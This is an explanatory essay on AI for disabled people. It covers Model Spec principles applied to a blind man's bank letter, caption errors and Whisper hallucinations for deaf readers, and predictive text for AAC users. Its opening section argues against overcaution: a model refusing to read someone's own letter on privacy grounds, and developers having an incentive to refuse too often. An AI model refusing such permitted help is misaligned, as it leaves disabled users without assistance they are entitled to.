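OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

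OpenAI wants its models to point out information the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to the user, according to a passage the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. It doesn't want them to follow instructions only literally, but it also doesn't want them to decide privately what someone "really" wants, "risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for this restraint: if OpenAI trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions for a very large number of people.

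Suppose a blind man photographs a letter from his bank and asks, "Who is this from?" The letter gives him 14 days to dispute a charge, and a fold hides the last digit of the amount.

Giving only the bank's name would be literally correct, but it would not tell him about the deadline. Under the passage on intent, the app should name the bank, mention the deadline and offer to read the whole letter. To meet the requirement of honesty, it must say that one digit is hidden rather than fill in a likely one. It should respect his agency by letting him decide whether to dispute the charge.

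Privacy concerns, however, could lead a cautious model to refuse because the letter contains an account number. Mowshowitz reports that the new Spec puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information" when explaining the purpose of its highest-ranking rules. But reading the letter to the man holding it exposes nothing that a sighted person in his place couldn't see. The letter may not be his, but a sighted person could read a neighbour's letter without an app. A refusal would therefore mainly stop blind people from reading their own post. The app could still warn him before reading the account number aloud in case someone else is listening.

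Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are too obvious to show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The bank letter would be a more useful example, since a crude privacy rule and respect for the user's agency lead to opposite answers. A group photo would be even harder, because it involves other people's privacy as well as the user's.

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action and contrasts them with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A model with good judgement might recognise that reading the bank letter harms no one, even if no rule covers the case. But a clear rule lets blind users know in advance what an app will refuse, and they can challenge a refusal that breaks it. No direct evidence shows which approach serves blind users better.

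The developer's own interests can also affect what a model refuses. In an earlier edition of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A company worried about privacy complaints has a reason to make its models refuse too often, because wrongly reading a letter may attract more attention than refusing to read one. Principal fidelity requires developers to count such refusals as failures too.

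Publishing rules also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A blind user who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model is following a rule or misapplying one. It would help if the app named the rule and told the user that a better photo wouldn't change the answer.

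## How automatic captions fail deaf readers, and how doubt can be shown

A deaf person can't replay a live conversation the way a blind person can photograph a label again. Someone reading captions has a few seconds to read each line, watch the speaker's face and decide whether the words make sense before the next line arrives.

Many caption users have some other evidence of what was said. Hard-of-hearing people may catch part of the sound, and many deaf people lip-read. But these sources often fail on the same words as the software. For example, "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike and look much the same on the lips.

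### From voice to screen

Suppose a doctor tells a deaf patient, "Take it four times a day." His phone's microphone picks up her voice and other sounds in the room. In a speech recogniser such as Whisper, OpenAI's widely used open model, a neural network called the encoder turns the sound into numbers. A second neural network, the decoder, then writes the text piece by piece.

A live captioning app has to show text before the doctor finishes speaking. It transcribes the first second or two of sound, then revises the last few words as more sound arrives. The patient may first see "Take it for", which changes to "Take it four times a day" a moment later. After a while the app stops revising, so if the doctor pauses after "four", "for" may stay on the screen. A longer wait gives the recogniser more context, but the patient gets the text later.

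The software also adds punctuation, which can change an instruction. If the patient asks whether two tablets a day are enough, "No, more than two" tells him to take a higher dose, while "No more than two" sets a limit. Some apps label speakers too. Without labels, a patient who was looking at the screen and didn't see who spoke can't tell whether "You can stop on Friday" was the doctor's instruction or his wife's guess.

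### Which speech causes errors

Recognisers work best on speech that resembles their training data. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, measured a word error rate (WER) of 3.5% for Whisper large-v3 on clear recordings of people reading English aloud. The rate was 31.8% on everyday Malaysian speech and 34.5% on speech mixed with background noise. Malaysian speakers often mix Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil in one sentence, so the 31.8% reflects more than accent.

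Noise covers quiet sounds first, such as the "n" that separates "fifteen" from "fifty". Overlapping speakers are harder still because a single microphone adds their voices together. The recogniser may transcribe one person and drop the other, or join half of one sentence to half of another.

Automatic captioning systems can get jargon and names wrong even in a quiet room, because they give unusual words a low prior probability. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026), automatic captions turned "TikTok" into "tick tock", and names uncommon in English were a frequent problem. A rare drug name could be replaced by a common one in the same way.

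Many deaf people also speak, and the people around them may need captions to understand them. *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026) cites error rates above 70% on deaf-accented speech, even for highly intelligible speakers. Yet in *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), Amazon's Alexa made no recognition errors for half of the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, recognised nothing two others said, and had error rates between 0.6% and 31% for the rest. Short commands are probably easier to recognise than conversation, but the spread also shows that an average error rate is a poor guide to how well a system will recognise any one speaker.

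The pattern is similar for dysarthria, a group of speech disorders caused by conditions such as cerebral palsy. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on eight speakers. The best services got only 1% to 2% of words wrong for mild dysarthria, but every service got more than 51% wrong for severe cases. The four services that used multimodal language models did no better than the others on severe dysarthria, although such models might be able to work out unclear words from context. One of them, GPT-4o, sometimes switched to another language. Telling it to transcribe word for word cut its error rate on severely dysarthric speech from 60% to 53%.

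Captioning errors can also be hard to spot when the wrong word fits the context. An 85-year-old participant in *EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2026) said that captions of his own speech sometimes changed a word "because it doesn't fit the context". He could notice this because he knew what he had said, but a deaf person reading someone else's words doesn't know what was said. A deaf reader who sees "wait fif tea minutes" can tell that something went wrong and may even guess what, but has no such warning if the caption wrongly says "wait fifty minutes".

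### Text that nobody spoke

When nobody is speaking, a speech recogniser can produce text based entirely on patterns it learned in training. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. According to *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), silence, noise or music in such data may be paired with unrelated text, so the model learns to produce fluent sentences when there is no speech.

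The best-known study of the problem, Koenecke et al. (2024), used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. According to Zolkepli's summary, about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied false authority. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused for longer, and long pauses are a symptom of aphasia. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) tested a modified version of Whisper on recordings from that study. The modified version produced no harmful inventions, but it got stuck in repetitive loops on ten recordings.

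Later tests used audio without speech, so every word in the output was invented. Zolkepli's results for two versions of Whisper show that the problem is hard to fix. The second version had extra training on Malay speech and on recordings without speech.

| Share of clips | Whisper large-v3 | Malaysian version |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words in silence (42 clips) | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| Invented words over music (600 clips) | 97.0% | 31.0% |
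| Invented words over other sounds (1,168 clips) | 89.9% | 9.3% |
| Recovered a phrase that someone really said | 69.8% | 41.1% |

The Malaysian version invented far less text but missed more real speech. It wrote nothing for 58% of the clips in which a word or phrase was repeated. This is a bad trade-off for deaf readers, who can't see from the captions that a sentence is missing. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on recordings without speech and on synthetic speech containing the phrases it tended to invent. The best model wrote words for only 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the real phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of a separate set of difficult recordings without speech.

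These tests used the model alone. Many captioning apps first use a voice detector to skip silence, so their users should see fewer invented words. Published rates also depend on what researchers count. Whisper large-v3 wrote something for all 42 silent clips, but sometimes only a full stop. An earlier study, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), found text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. Rates vary by setting too. Zolkepli searched existing collections for invented words and long loops, and found them in 55% of clips from noisy online videos, 2.9% from meetings recorded at a distance and 0.4% from conference calls.

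Recognisers invent text during real speech too. For *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators checked the output of seven recognisers on 3,611 clips from company earnings calls. They found inventions in 21% to 44% of the clips, depending on the recogniser. *HALAS* used clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so everyday rates should be much lower. Only about 1% of the outputs contained loops of repeated text, which a reader would spot at once. On average, the ten most common phrases made up 55% of a recogniser's inventions, and these were mostly ordinary words such as "okay", "good" and "thank you".

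Even invented words that look harmless in a list can mislead a reader. If a doctor falls silent while reading a test result and the caption shows "Okay, good", the patient may take it as news about his health. Software can't reliably catch these inventions either. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tested on Whisper large-v3 found 59% of the outputs containing them, and 46% of its alarms were false.

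### What word error rate misses

Written as a formula, WER combines the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) in a caption of N spoken words:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Equal scores can hide very different effects on meaning.

| Spoken | Caption | Errors | WER | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not take this tablet with alcohol | Do take this tablet with alcohol | 1 | 14% | Reversed |
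| Well, take this tablet with some water | Take this tablet with some water | 1 | 14% | None |
| Do not take this tablet with alcohol | Don't take this tablet with alcohol | 2 | 29% | None |
| No, more than two | No more than two | 0 | 0% | A higher dose becomes a limit |

Dropping either "not" or "well" is one error in seven words. Writing "don't" for "do not" scores worse, unless the scoring software treats them as the same. The last caption scores perfectly because standard WER ignores punctuation. WER can't score words invented during silence, because N, the number of words spoken, is zero.

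Deaf readers may be especially likely to overlook the missing "not". *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions* (2017) describes a hypothesis that many deaf adults work out a sentence's meaning from its main content words and pay less attention to the rest. Here the content words "take", "tablet" and "alcohol" are the same with or without the "not". If the hypothesis is right, a metric for deaf readers has to account for which words are wrong as well as how many.

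Two other metrics try to do this. ACE2 weights each error by the importance of the word and by how far the caption's meaning is from the original. NER, which regulators in several countries use, has trained evaluators judge how serious each error is and also count mistakes in punctuation and speaker labels. A NER score of at least 98 out of 100 counts as good.

### How caption users rate what they see

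Thompson and colleagues tested whether any of these metrics match the experience of caption users. All but one of the researchers are deaf or hard of hearing. They recruited 216 regular caption users in the United States: 126 deaf, 57 hard of hearing, 28 hearing, and five who gave another answer or none. Each watched 16 of 70 clips the team had recorded from live news, financial, sports, talk and competition programmes. Some took the survey twice, and participants rated 4,832 viewings in all.

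Every clip came in four versions. Two used the original broadcast captions. People had probably produced most of these, but the researchers couldn't confirm this. The other two used automatic captions from AppTek, a company that supplies American broadcasters. For each type of caption, one version was in time with the sound and the other had a realistic delay. Participants rated the quality of the captions and their own understanding from 1 to 7.

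| Captions | Average delay | Quality | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, in time | None | 5.09 | 5.65 |
| Broadcast, as shown on TV | 8.5 seconds | 3.66 | 4.74 |
| Automatic, in time | None | 5.20 | 5.70 |
| Automatic, delayed | 2 seconds | 4.81 | 5.49 |

Without a delay, viewers rated the two kinds of captions almost equally, although their error rates differed greatly. The next table shows the average scores and their correlation with the quality ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

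| Metric | Broadcast score | Automatic score | Correlation, broadcast | Correlation, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER (lower is better) | 33.8% | 17.2% | −0.69 | −0.39 |
| ACE2 (lower is better) | 0.67 | 0.52 | −0.63 | −0.29 |
| NER (higher is better) | 95.3 | 94.3 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

The automatic captions scored about twice as well as the broadcast ones on WER, but viewers did not perceive this difference. ACE2 was also biased towards the automatic captions, but less so. The broadcast captions scored slightly better on NER, largely because its evaluators penalised the automatic ones for missing speaker labels and incorrect punctuation. Only 11 of the 70 broadcast transcripts and four of the automatic ones reached the NER standard of 98.

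The metrics were also much worse at distinguishing good automatic captions from bad ones. Differences in WER accounted for 47% of the variation in ratings between broadcast clips, but only 15% between automatic clips. Thompson and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics is neutral between technologies. Part of the gap may arise because the automatic captions varied less in quality, and a narrower range of scores weakens a correlation. By a rough calculation, the narrower range alone would weaken the WER correlation from the −0.69 found for broadcast clips to about −0.55, but the correlation for automatic clips was weaker still, at −0.39.

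Unnoticed errors could explain some of the rest, though the study didn't test this. The broadcast captions commonly left out whole passages, which viewers can often notice because the speaker's lips are moving. A plausible wrong word is harder to notice, so it may not lower the quality rating or the viewer's sense of having understood.

Delay had a large effect on ratings. Viewers rated broadcast captions lower the longer they were delayed, and even a two-second delay made automatic captions less popular. Hard-of-hearing viewers judged delay most harshly, rating delayed broadcast captions about two points lower than the same captions in sync. Many of them listen while they read, so late captions conflict with what they hear. One participant would "rather have incomplete captions in sync with the spoken words" than better ones that lag behind.

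The participants were watching television, so this preference may not apply to a medical appointment, where a missing word can do more harm than a late one. In addition, 77% of them had a university degree, and the study tested only one company's automatic captions. The study is strong evidence that WER can't rank captions by how good they seem to viewers, but it doesn't show which captions lead to the fewest dangerous misunderstandings.

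### How a recogniser scores its own words

Since caption users can't notice every error, an app could mark the words that the recogniser was unsure about. At each step, the decoder gives every possible next piece of text a score, z. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

Suppose the only serious candidates are "fifteen" with a score of 3 and "fifty" with a score of 5. Then "fifty" gets a probability of 88%, and the app may use this as the word's confidence value. If a word is split into pieces, the software combines their probabilities, for example by averaging them. Some developers instead train a separate network to estimate confidence.

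Softmax confidence is often too high. Developers can lower it by dividing all the scores by a constant before applying the formula. With a constant of 2, the confidence in "fifty" falls to 73%. But the app still shows "fifty", and if the rest of the sentence makes that word very likely, the confidence can stay high even though the doctor said "fifteen".

The app also can't mark a word that is missing from the caption. If the recogniser drops "not" from "Do not take this tablet with alcohol", each remaining word may still have a high confidence score, and the reader sees no sign of the gap.

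Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested how well confidence scores can be used to find transcription errors. They ran 90 three-minute English recordings through nine recognisers and flagged every word below a certain confidence score as a suspected error. Depending on the recogniser, this caught 36% to 64% of the wrong words, but 45% to 59% of the flagged words had been transcribed correctly. Google's recogniser had a word error rate of 24% but an average confidence of 94%.

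Whisper's figures show what this would mean for a reader. Suppose a caption has 1,000 words, 80 of them wrong.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as doubtful | 43 | 47 | 90 |
| Not marked | 37 | 873 | 910 |

Marked words are wrong 48% of the time, compared with 4% for unmarked words, so the marks are informative. But almost half of the errors are unmarked, and a reader who trusts the unmarked words will accept them.

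Live captions would probably do worse. Kuhn and colleagues chose the best cut-off for each recording afterwards, which an app can't do during a conversation. They also excluded words the captions left out, since these have no confidence score. Judging from the overall error rates, these omissions made up nearly a fifth of all errors, so confidence marks could reveal closer to four in ten errors than half.

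### What readers make of marked words

Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition*, studied ways to mark uncertain words in captions of one-to-one meetings. They asked 21 deaf and hard-of-hearing people in one study and 107 in another to compare styles. Participants liked italics, underlining and bold yellow text, but after trying the marks, some preferred captions without any.

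In *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (Samaradiyakara, Pathirage and colleagues, 2025), 24 students aged 13 to 19 at a school for the deaf used augmented-reality glasses to read captions of lessons in Sinhala, a Sri Lankan language. The researchers marked every word whose confidence score was below 99.5%. The students rated each caption style out of 5.

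| Mark | Clear and understandable | Easy to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Red squiggly line | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Emoticon beside the word | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Bold | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Italics | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| No mark | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Students found plain captions the least distracting, followed by captions with squiggly lines or italics, then those with bold text or emoticons. They ranked the squiggly line highest overall, with the emoticon close behind, so they accepted some distraction in return for a clear warning.

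These results show which marks students noticed and liked, but not whether the marks improved their understanding. The evidence on comprehension is thin and mixed. Kuhn and colleagues mention one study that found that highlighting words that were probably correct improved readers' confidence and comprehension, and others that found no significant benefit from coloured text.

A student who helped Samaradiyakara and colleagues design the marks said, "If I know the words with errors, I can focus on lip-reading". In live conversation, however, the mark appears after the speaker has said the word, too late to lip-read it. The mark may still prompt the reader to watch the speaker's face for the next few words, or to ask the speaker about the word.

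The cut-off also affects how people react to the highlighting. Kuhn and colleagues had 36 hearing people correct German transcripts while listening to the recordings. With a cut-off of 99%, the software highlighted 13% to 21% of the words, which participants found excessive and often wrong. With a lower cut-off, it highlighted about 4%, which was more popular. Neither cut-off helped people correct more errors: they removed 47% without highlighting, 48% with the lower cut-off and 45% with the higher one. Ten of the 16 people who commented on the highlighting called it irritating, and seven said they had started to ignore it.

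Deaf readers might get more from the marks than these participants, who could hear the errors for themselves. But deaf readers are also less able to dismiss a false alarm, because they can't easily check the captions against the audio.

### Better captions or faster ones

The simplest way to improve automatic captions is to wait longer before finalising the text, so that the recogniser can use more of the sentence. Thompson and colleagues' results suggest that viewers would dislike much extra delay. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people preferred fast, word-for-word captions to edited ones that arrived later, but liked human editing when the delay was small. An app could show a quick version first and correct it in place, but it would need to mark the changed words, because someone who has already read "fifty" may not notice that it has changed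 to "fifteen".

Human captioners type on special keyboards or repeat the speech clearly into a recogniser, a method called respeaking. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of Spanish news which found that respeaking produced fewer errors and less delay than a fully automatic system. A captioner who can't hear a word can say so or ask the speaker to repeat it. But professional captioners are expensive, and the patient has to book one and accept another person listening to his appointment. Captioners also leave words out when they fall behind, as the broadcast captions show.

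Hearing people in the conversation could also correct the captions. Participants in the German test removed about half of the errors in real time, but they had nothing else to do, whereas a doctor would also have to think about the patient.

Wu and Jain tried to make each correction useful more than once. Their system, EvolveCaptions, captions the speech of a deaf or hard-of-hearing person and learns from the errors:

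- A hearing partner corrects wrong words in the live caption or marks them as uncertain.
- The speaker can approve, change or undo each correction.
- GPT-4 writes a short sentence containing each corrected word, and the speaker records it or skips it.
- The system trains that speaker's own copy of a small Whisper model on the recordings, which takes less than a minute.

Twelve deaf or hard-of-hearing speakers and six hearing partners tested the system over Zoom. Each speaker read five texts of about 600 words, with a round of training after each of the first four. The median word error rate fell from 49.5% to 34.5%, and all 12 speakers saw an improvement. Training used a median of 43 recordings, totaling under five minutes of speech, and an average of 72 corrections or marks by the hearing partner.

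The final captions from EvolveCaptions still had about one error for every three words. The study used scripts, and conversation would probably be harder because people interrupt and change the subject. EvolveCaptions helps other people understand a deaf speaker, so it doesn't directly help the patient read his doctor's words. Its approach to checking is still useful there, because the speaker knows what she said and makes the final decision about the text.

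A language model can clean up captions without human effort, but it may remove the clues that readers use to spot errors. Suppose the doctor says "wait fifteen minutes" and the recogniser writes "wait fif tea minutes". The caption has one substitution and one insertion against three spoken words, a word error rate (WER) of 67%. If a language model changes it to "wait fifty minutes", the WER falls to 33%, but the patient no longer has a reason to doubt the number.

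*Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) found that language models asked to correct transcripts may also change the grammar, continue the text, return nothing or alter facts. Wu and Jain describe a way to limit this by letting the model change only the words to which the recogniser gave low confidence scores. This reduces unnecessary changes, but it leaves errors with high scores uncorrected and can still replace an obvious error with a plausible one. An app that corrects captions should therefore let users see the original words and continue to mark the corrected ones as uncertain.

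### The cost of asking "did you say that?"

The most reliable way for a deaf reader to check a caption is to ask the speaker, who usually knows what she said. Under the rule for when checking is worthwhile, the high chance of finding an error must be weighed against the substantial drawbacks of asking. The question interrupts the conversation and draws attention to the reader's deafness. If the caption was right, it may also look as if the reader wasn't paying attention.

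Confidence marks don't remove this burden. At 150 words a minute, the Whisper example's rate of 90 marks per 1,000 words means about 13 marks a minute, which is too many for anyone to ask about, and half of them would be false alarms. An app would do better to reserve its most noticeable mark for doubtful numbers, drug names and negatives, since a mistake in a word like "well" is rarely worth asking about.

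Deaf people also suffer socially when captions get their own speech wrong. One participant in the EvolveCaptions study described becoming anxious in work meetings and wondering whether her pronunciation was to blame. Another didn't "want to burden colleagues or friends" with corrections, and several preferred help from people who already knew their voice well. Listeners may also judge the speaker by the captions. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment in which subtitle errors lowered ratings of the speaker and what they said.

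The hearing person can do some of this work. If the doctor can see the captions, she can compare them with what she meant and correct a wrong dose before the patient has to ask. She may still overlook a missing "not", because people tend to read what they expect. For important instructions, the patient can repeat the point in his own words: "So I can drink with these?" This sounds like an ordinary question, and it works even when the caption shows no sign of an error.

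## How predictive text shapes what AAC users say

Predictive text can change what AAC users say even when they notice that a suggestion differs from what they meant. Like speakers whose words are captioned wrongly, they know what they intended to say, but typing a correction may take minutes while the other person waits.

### From single words to whole sentences

Older AAC software predicts the next word from the last few, typically up to four, based on how often word sequences occur in a large body of text. A large language model can use much more, including everything the user has typed, earlier turns of the conversation and stored facts about her. This allows what Frisch and colleagues call "big swing" predictions, which cover several words or a whole sentence.

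Lingraphica, a company that sells AAC tools, offers a feature called Conversations that transcribes what the other person says and suggests several complete replies. Users can add keywords to steer the suggestions or press a button to get new ones.

Such tools depend on speech recognition, so they are also prone to the errors of automatic captions. If a doctor asks "Has the pain gone?" and the software transcribes "Has the pain grown?", the suggested replies will answer the wrong question. A user who heard the doctor will probably notice, but she then has to type the answer herself.

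The software ranks possible messages by how well they fit what the user has typed and how likely they are in the context, following the logic of Bayes' rule. Suppose a colleague invites the nonspeaking woman from the office kitchen to a party, and she has typed only "I". Every reply that starts with "I" fits equally well, so the software ranks them only by how likely they are in the context. "I'd love to come" may appear at the top even if she was about to write "I hate parties".

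*Let's look before we leap*, a position paper from the AAC app maker AssistiveWare, warns that a statistically likely reply may not match what the user intends. It adds that AAC users tend to have unique vocabularies, which makes the problem worse.

Apps also differ in how much control they give over a suggestion. Some place it in a text box for editing, some let the user accept only the first few words, and some speak it as soon as she selects it.

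### Abbreviations and keywords

The more information the user provides, the less the model has to guess. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*, tested SpeakFaster, a system that lets people type only the first letter of each word:

1. The user types "ishpitb" for "I saw him play in the bedroom".
2. A language model receives these letters and the earlier turns of the conversation, and returns five possible sentences.
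3. If one is right, the user selects it and the device speaks it.
4. If one is nearly right but ends in "backyard", she selects that word, and a second model offers alternatives that also begin with "b".
5. If none is close, she spells out part or all of a word, and the first model tries again.

In the worst case she spells out every word, so she can still say anything she wants.

In a simulation with an ideal user, SpeakFaster saved 66% of keystrokes, compared with 48% for the prediction in Google's phone keyboard. These figures count the clicks needed to choose and correct suggestions. For messages of up to ten words, the initials alone were enough about two-thirds of the time when the model had the conversation as context, and about half as often without it.

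Cai and colleagues then tested the system with two men who typed with their eyes and had ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. The table shows their average speeds in words per minute.

| Participant and task | Usual keyboard | SpeakFaster | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab participant, scripted replies | 4.05 | 6.54 | 61% |
| Lab participant, his own replies | 4.37 | 6.38 | 46% |
| Field participant, his own replies | 8.1 | 10.4 | 29% |

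The 46% gain could be due to chance, because it comes from few replies. The 29% gain compares six months of everyday typing with 27 phrases from test conversations, so the conditions weren't the same.

SpeakFaster made no significant difference overall to the speed of 19 people without disabilities who typed on phones. They were 13% faster with scripted replies but 10% slower with their own. They pressed far fewer keys, but reading the suggestions took up the time this saved. The lab participant with ALS also took a long time to choose a sentence, about 13 seconds for scripted replies and 21 for his own. But each keypress took him 3.5 to 5 seconds, so he gained more from pressing fewer keys.

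Initials can also hide a negation. SpeakFaster shortens a contraction to one letter, so "I can come tomorrow" and "I can't come tomorrow" both become "icct". If both sentences appear in the list, the user has to spot an apostrophe and a "t" to avoid saying the opposite of what she means.

Typing every word of a sentence wastes effort on words like "the" and "is", which reveal little about the message. Shen (2022) described KWickChat, a system in which users type only keywords instead. According to *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, KWickChat's model combines the keywords with details about the user and what the other person has said.

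When users enter only keywords, the model supplies more of the meaning. It could expand "Sister, hospital, Friday" into "My sister is going into hospital on Friday" or "My sister works at the hospital on Fridays". Cai and colleagues note that SpeakFaster gives users finer control over wording and sentence structure than keywords do.

A language model can expand a single word into a whole reply. In *The less I type, the better*, Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) had 12 AAC users try a language model in three tasks: extending short replies, answering questions about their lives and asking for help. In one example, the model expanded "OK", a reply to a question about how things were going, into suggestions that included the more cheerful "I'm doing well, thanks". Participants believed such phrases could save them time and effort, but wanted the phrases to reflect their own style and preferences.

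### What it costs to disagree

The average message in a seven-month log of one AAC user's conversations was 8.5 words long. The time it takes to type that many words depends on how the person types.

| Typing speed | Time for 8.5 words |
|---|---|
| 1.7 words a minute, the average with switch scanning | 5 minutes |
| 2 words a minute | 4 minutes 15 seconds |
| 15 words a minute | 34 seconds |
| 31 words a minute, the speed of the man who kept the log | 16 seconds |

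Accepting a suggestion takes seconds. Reading the list takes time as well, but the user spends that time whether or not she accepts anything.

Suppose a suggestion is close to what she meant, and the exact wording is worth a minute of her time. At 15 words a minute she will type her own version, which takes 34 seconds. At 2 words a minute she will accept the suggestion, because her own version would take more than four minutes. The suggestion is equally inaccurate in both cases. A user accepts a near miss when

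words to retype ÷ typing speed > time the exact wording is worth

This makes a user's acceptance of a suggestion weak evidence that the message is what they meant. In the invented example below, a fast and a slow typist each see 100 suggestions.

| Suggestion | Number | Accepted by fast typist | Accepted by slow typist |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she meant | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Near miss | 40 | 4 | 30 |
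| Clearly wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total accepted | | 44 | 70 |
| Accepted suggestions that were right | | 91% | 57% |

The software puts words the slow typist didn't mean into 30 of her messages, yet a developer who looked only at acceptance would conclude that it suits her better. Tiredness could have a similar effect, since Frisch and colleagues expect that people may accept more of these long predictions as they tire.

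Disagreeing with a prediction takes less effort if the user can repair the sentence without retyping it. When SpeakFaster offered the lab participant replacements for a single word, he took 5 to 7 seconds to choose one. Typing the seven letters of "bedroom" would have taken him 25 to 35 seconds. But the software offered the word he wanted only 21% of the time in his own replies, the situation closest to real conversation, compared with 58% in scripted ones.

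### Giving up control to be on time

Jokes are a hard test for AAC because a late joke usually fails. In *Why So Serious?*, Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven AAC users about humour. Six felt they were always falling behind in conversations and had little time to get a joke in.

Five of the seven then chatted with a researcher about invented situations, such as ordering a pizza, while testing four interfaces that listened to the conversation and suggested jokes. The simplest, "Full-auto", suggested one joke based on the last few sentences. The other three gave users more control. One let them choose keywords, and another let them select the remarks they wanted to joke about. The third led them through keywords and associations, then spoke the chosen joke immediately, without letting them edit it.

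Four people tried Full-auto, and none rated it unhelpful or ineffective. Two liked it best because it was simple. Weinberg and colleagues conclude that AAC users are willing to trade control for speed when timing matters.

However, giving people more control did not always slow their jokes down. The interface that let people select remarks scored highest for both timing and matching what they wanted to say. It also received the lowest ratings for helpfulness, partly because people who controlled it with a joystick or their eyes struggled to scroll through the conversation.

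People also used Full-auto very differently. One participant asked for new jokes at least 24 times, used three after editing them, and otherwise wrote their own. Another typed everything himself, perhaps because his on-screen keyboard covered the suggestions.

A third participant let the software answer when the researcher asked what she thought of pineapple on pizza. It generated a joke that the combination was strange but delicious, and it is unclear whether she agreed. She later said that the AI "matched my intentions and also influenced it". That influence matters little in a conversation about pizza, but it would make the same interface a poor way to tell a doctor how bad a pain is.

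### A model trained on one man's messages

A model trained on a user's own messages should need fewer corrections. Tobias Weinberg, who led the humour study and lost his speech at 15, tested this on himself. He and his colleagues describe the results in *I, Robot?*.

From November 2024 to May 2025, Weinberg used a custom phone app for his face-to-face conversations. It recorded 19,764 of his messages, but nothing that other people said. He usually showed people the screen instead of using a synthetic voice, so that his facial expression could convey the tone.

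Within two weeks, he noticed he was censoring himself. He swore and gossiped less and held back dark jokes, partly because he didn't want the model to learn them. He once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour without leaving a record. So the log was missing some of his normal speech even before anyone edited it.

The researchers then removed messages Weinberg didn't want to disclose, and an automatic filter deleted 269 that it classed as offensive. Weinberg also didn't trust a model to use swearing or dark humour appropriately, and wanted to decide for himself when to use them. The researchers call the resulting model "well-behaved", and it reflected only part of his personality.

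They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, which means they trained the existing model further, using Weinberg's messages. They trained it to complete each message from its first word, its first two words, and so on. Weinberg chose this model over several others because its suggestions sounded most like him in both English and Spanish.

He used it from June to August 2025. Whenever he pressed the space bar, the app showed a possible continuation in faint text, and he could accept all of it or only the first few words. The model received only the message he was typing, not the earlier conversation.

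Weinberg accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or 2.3%. He most often took a single word, but the average was 7.5 words and the longest was 55. If his messages were about as long as before, the model supplied roughly 2% of his words.

In 114 of those 153 messages, he accepted everything the model offered. Weinberg and colleagues take this as a sign of strong alignment with his intent, but the figure leaves out the thousands of messages in which he accepted no suggestion. It also includes messages containing things he hadn't planned to say. For example, when he was describing another researcher's study, the model added that the researcher "later analyzed the themes in the responses". He accepted the addition because it was accurate and useful.

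The model was most helpful when he explained his research. In one meeting, he accepted nine of its suggestions in full, totaling 74 words. It also switched easily between English and Argentine Spanish. It once suggested a slang word for a pizza crust that he would have used, even though the word wasn't in the training data.

The model did badly when the topic was specialised or changed quickly. While he helped a friend fix some code, its suggestions were often wrong or irrelevant in 66 of 68 messages. At an airport, he rejected all 130 suggestions. Over time, he also felt that the model was steering him towards familiar phrases and narrowing what he said.

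Some suggestions revealed private information at the wrong moment. When he began telling his family history, the model filled in details he had mentioned only once or twice in the training data. It brought up his religious background when he introduced himself at an academic event and when he chatted about the weekend. Since people read his screen as he typed, they could see these suggestions before he rejected them, and some attributed them to him.

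He averaged 42 words a minute with suggestions and 31 without. But speeds varied widely, and he accepted suggestions only when they suited him, so we can't tell how much of the difference the model caused. On average, he rated the model's helpfulness at 3.6 out of 5 and his control over how it represented him at 3.9.

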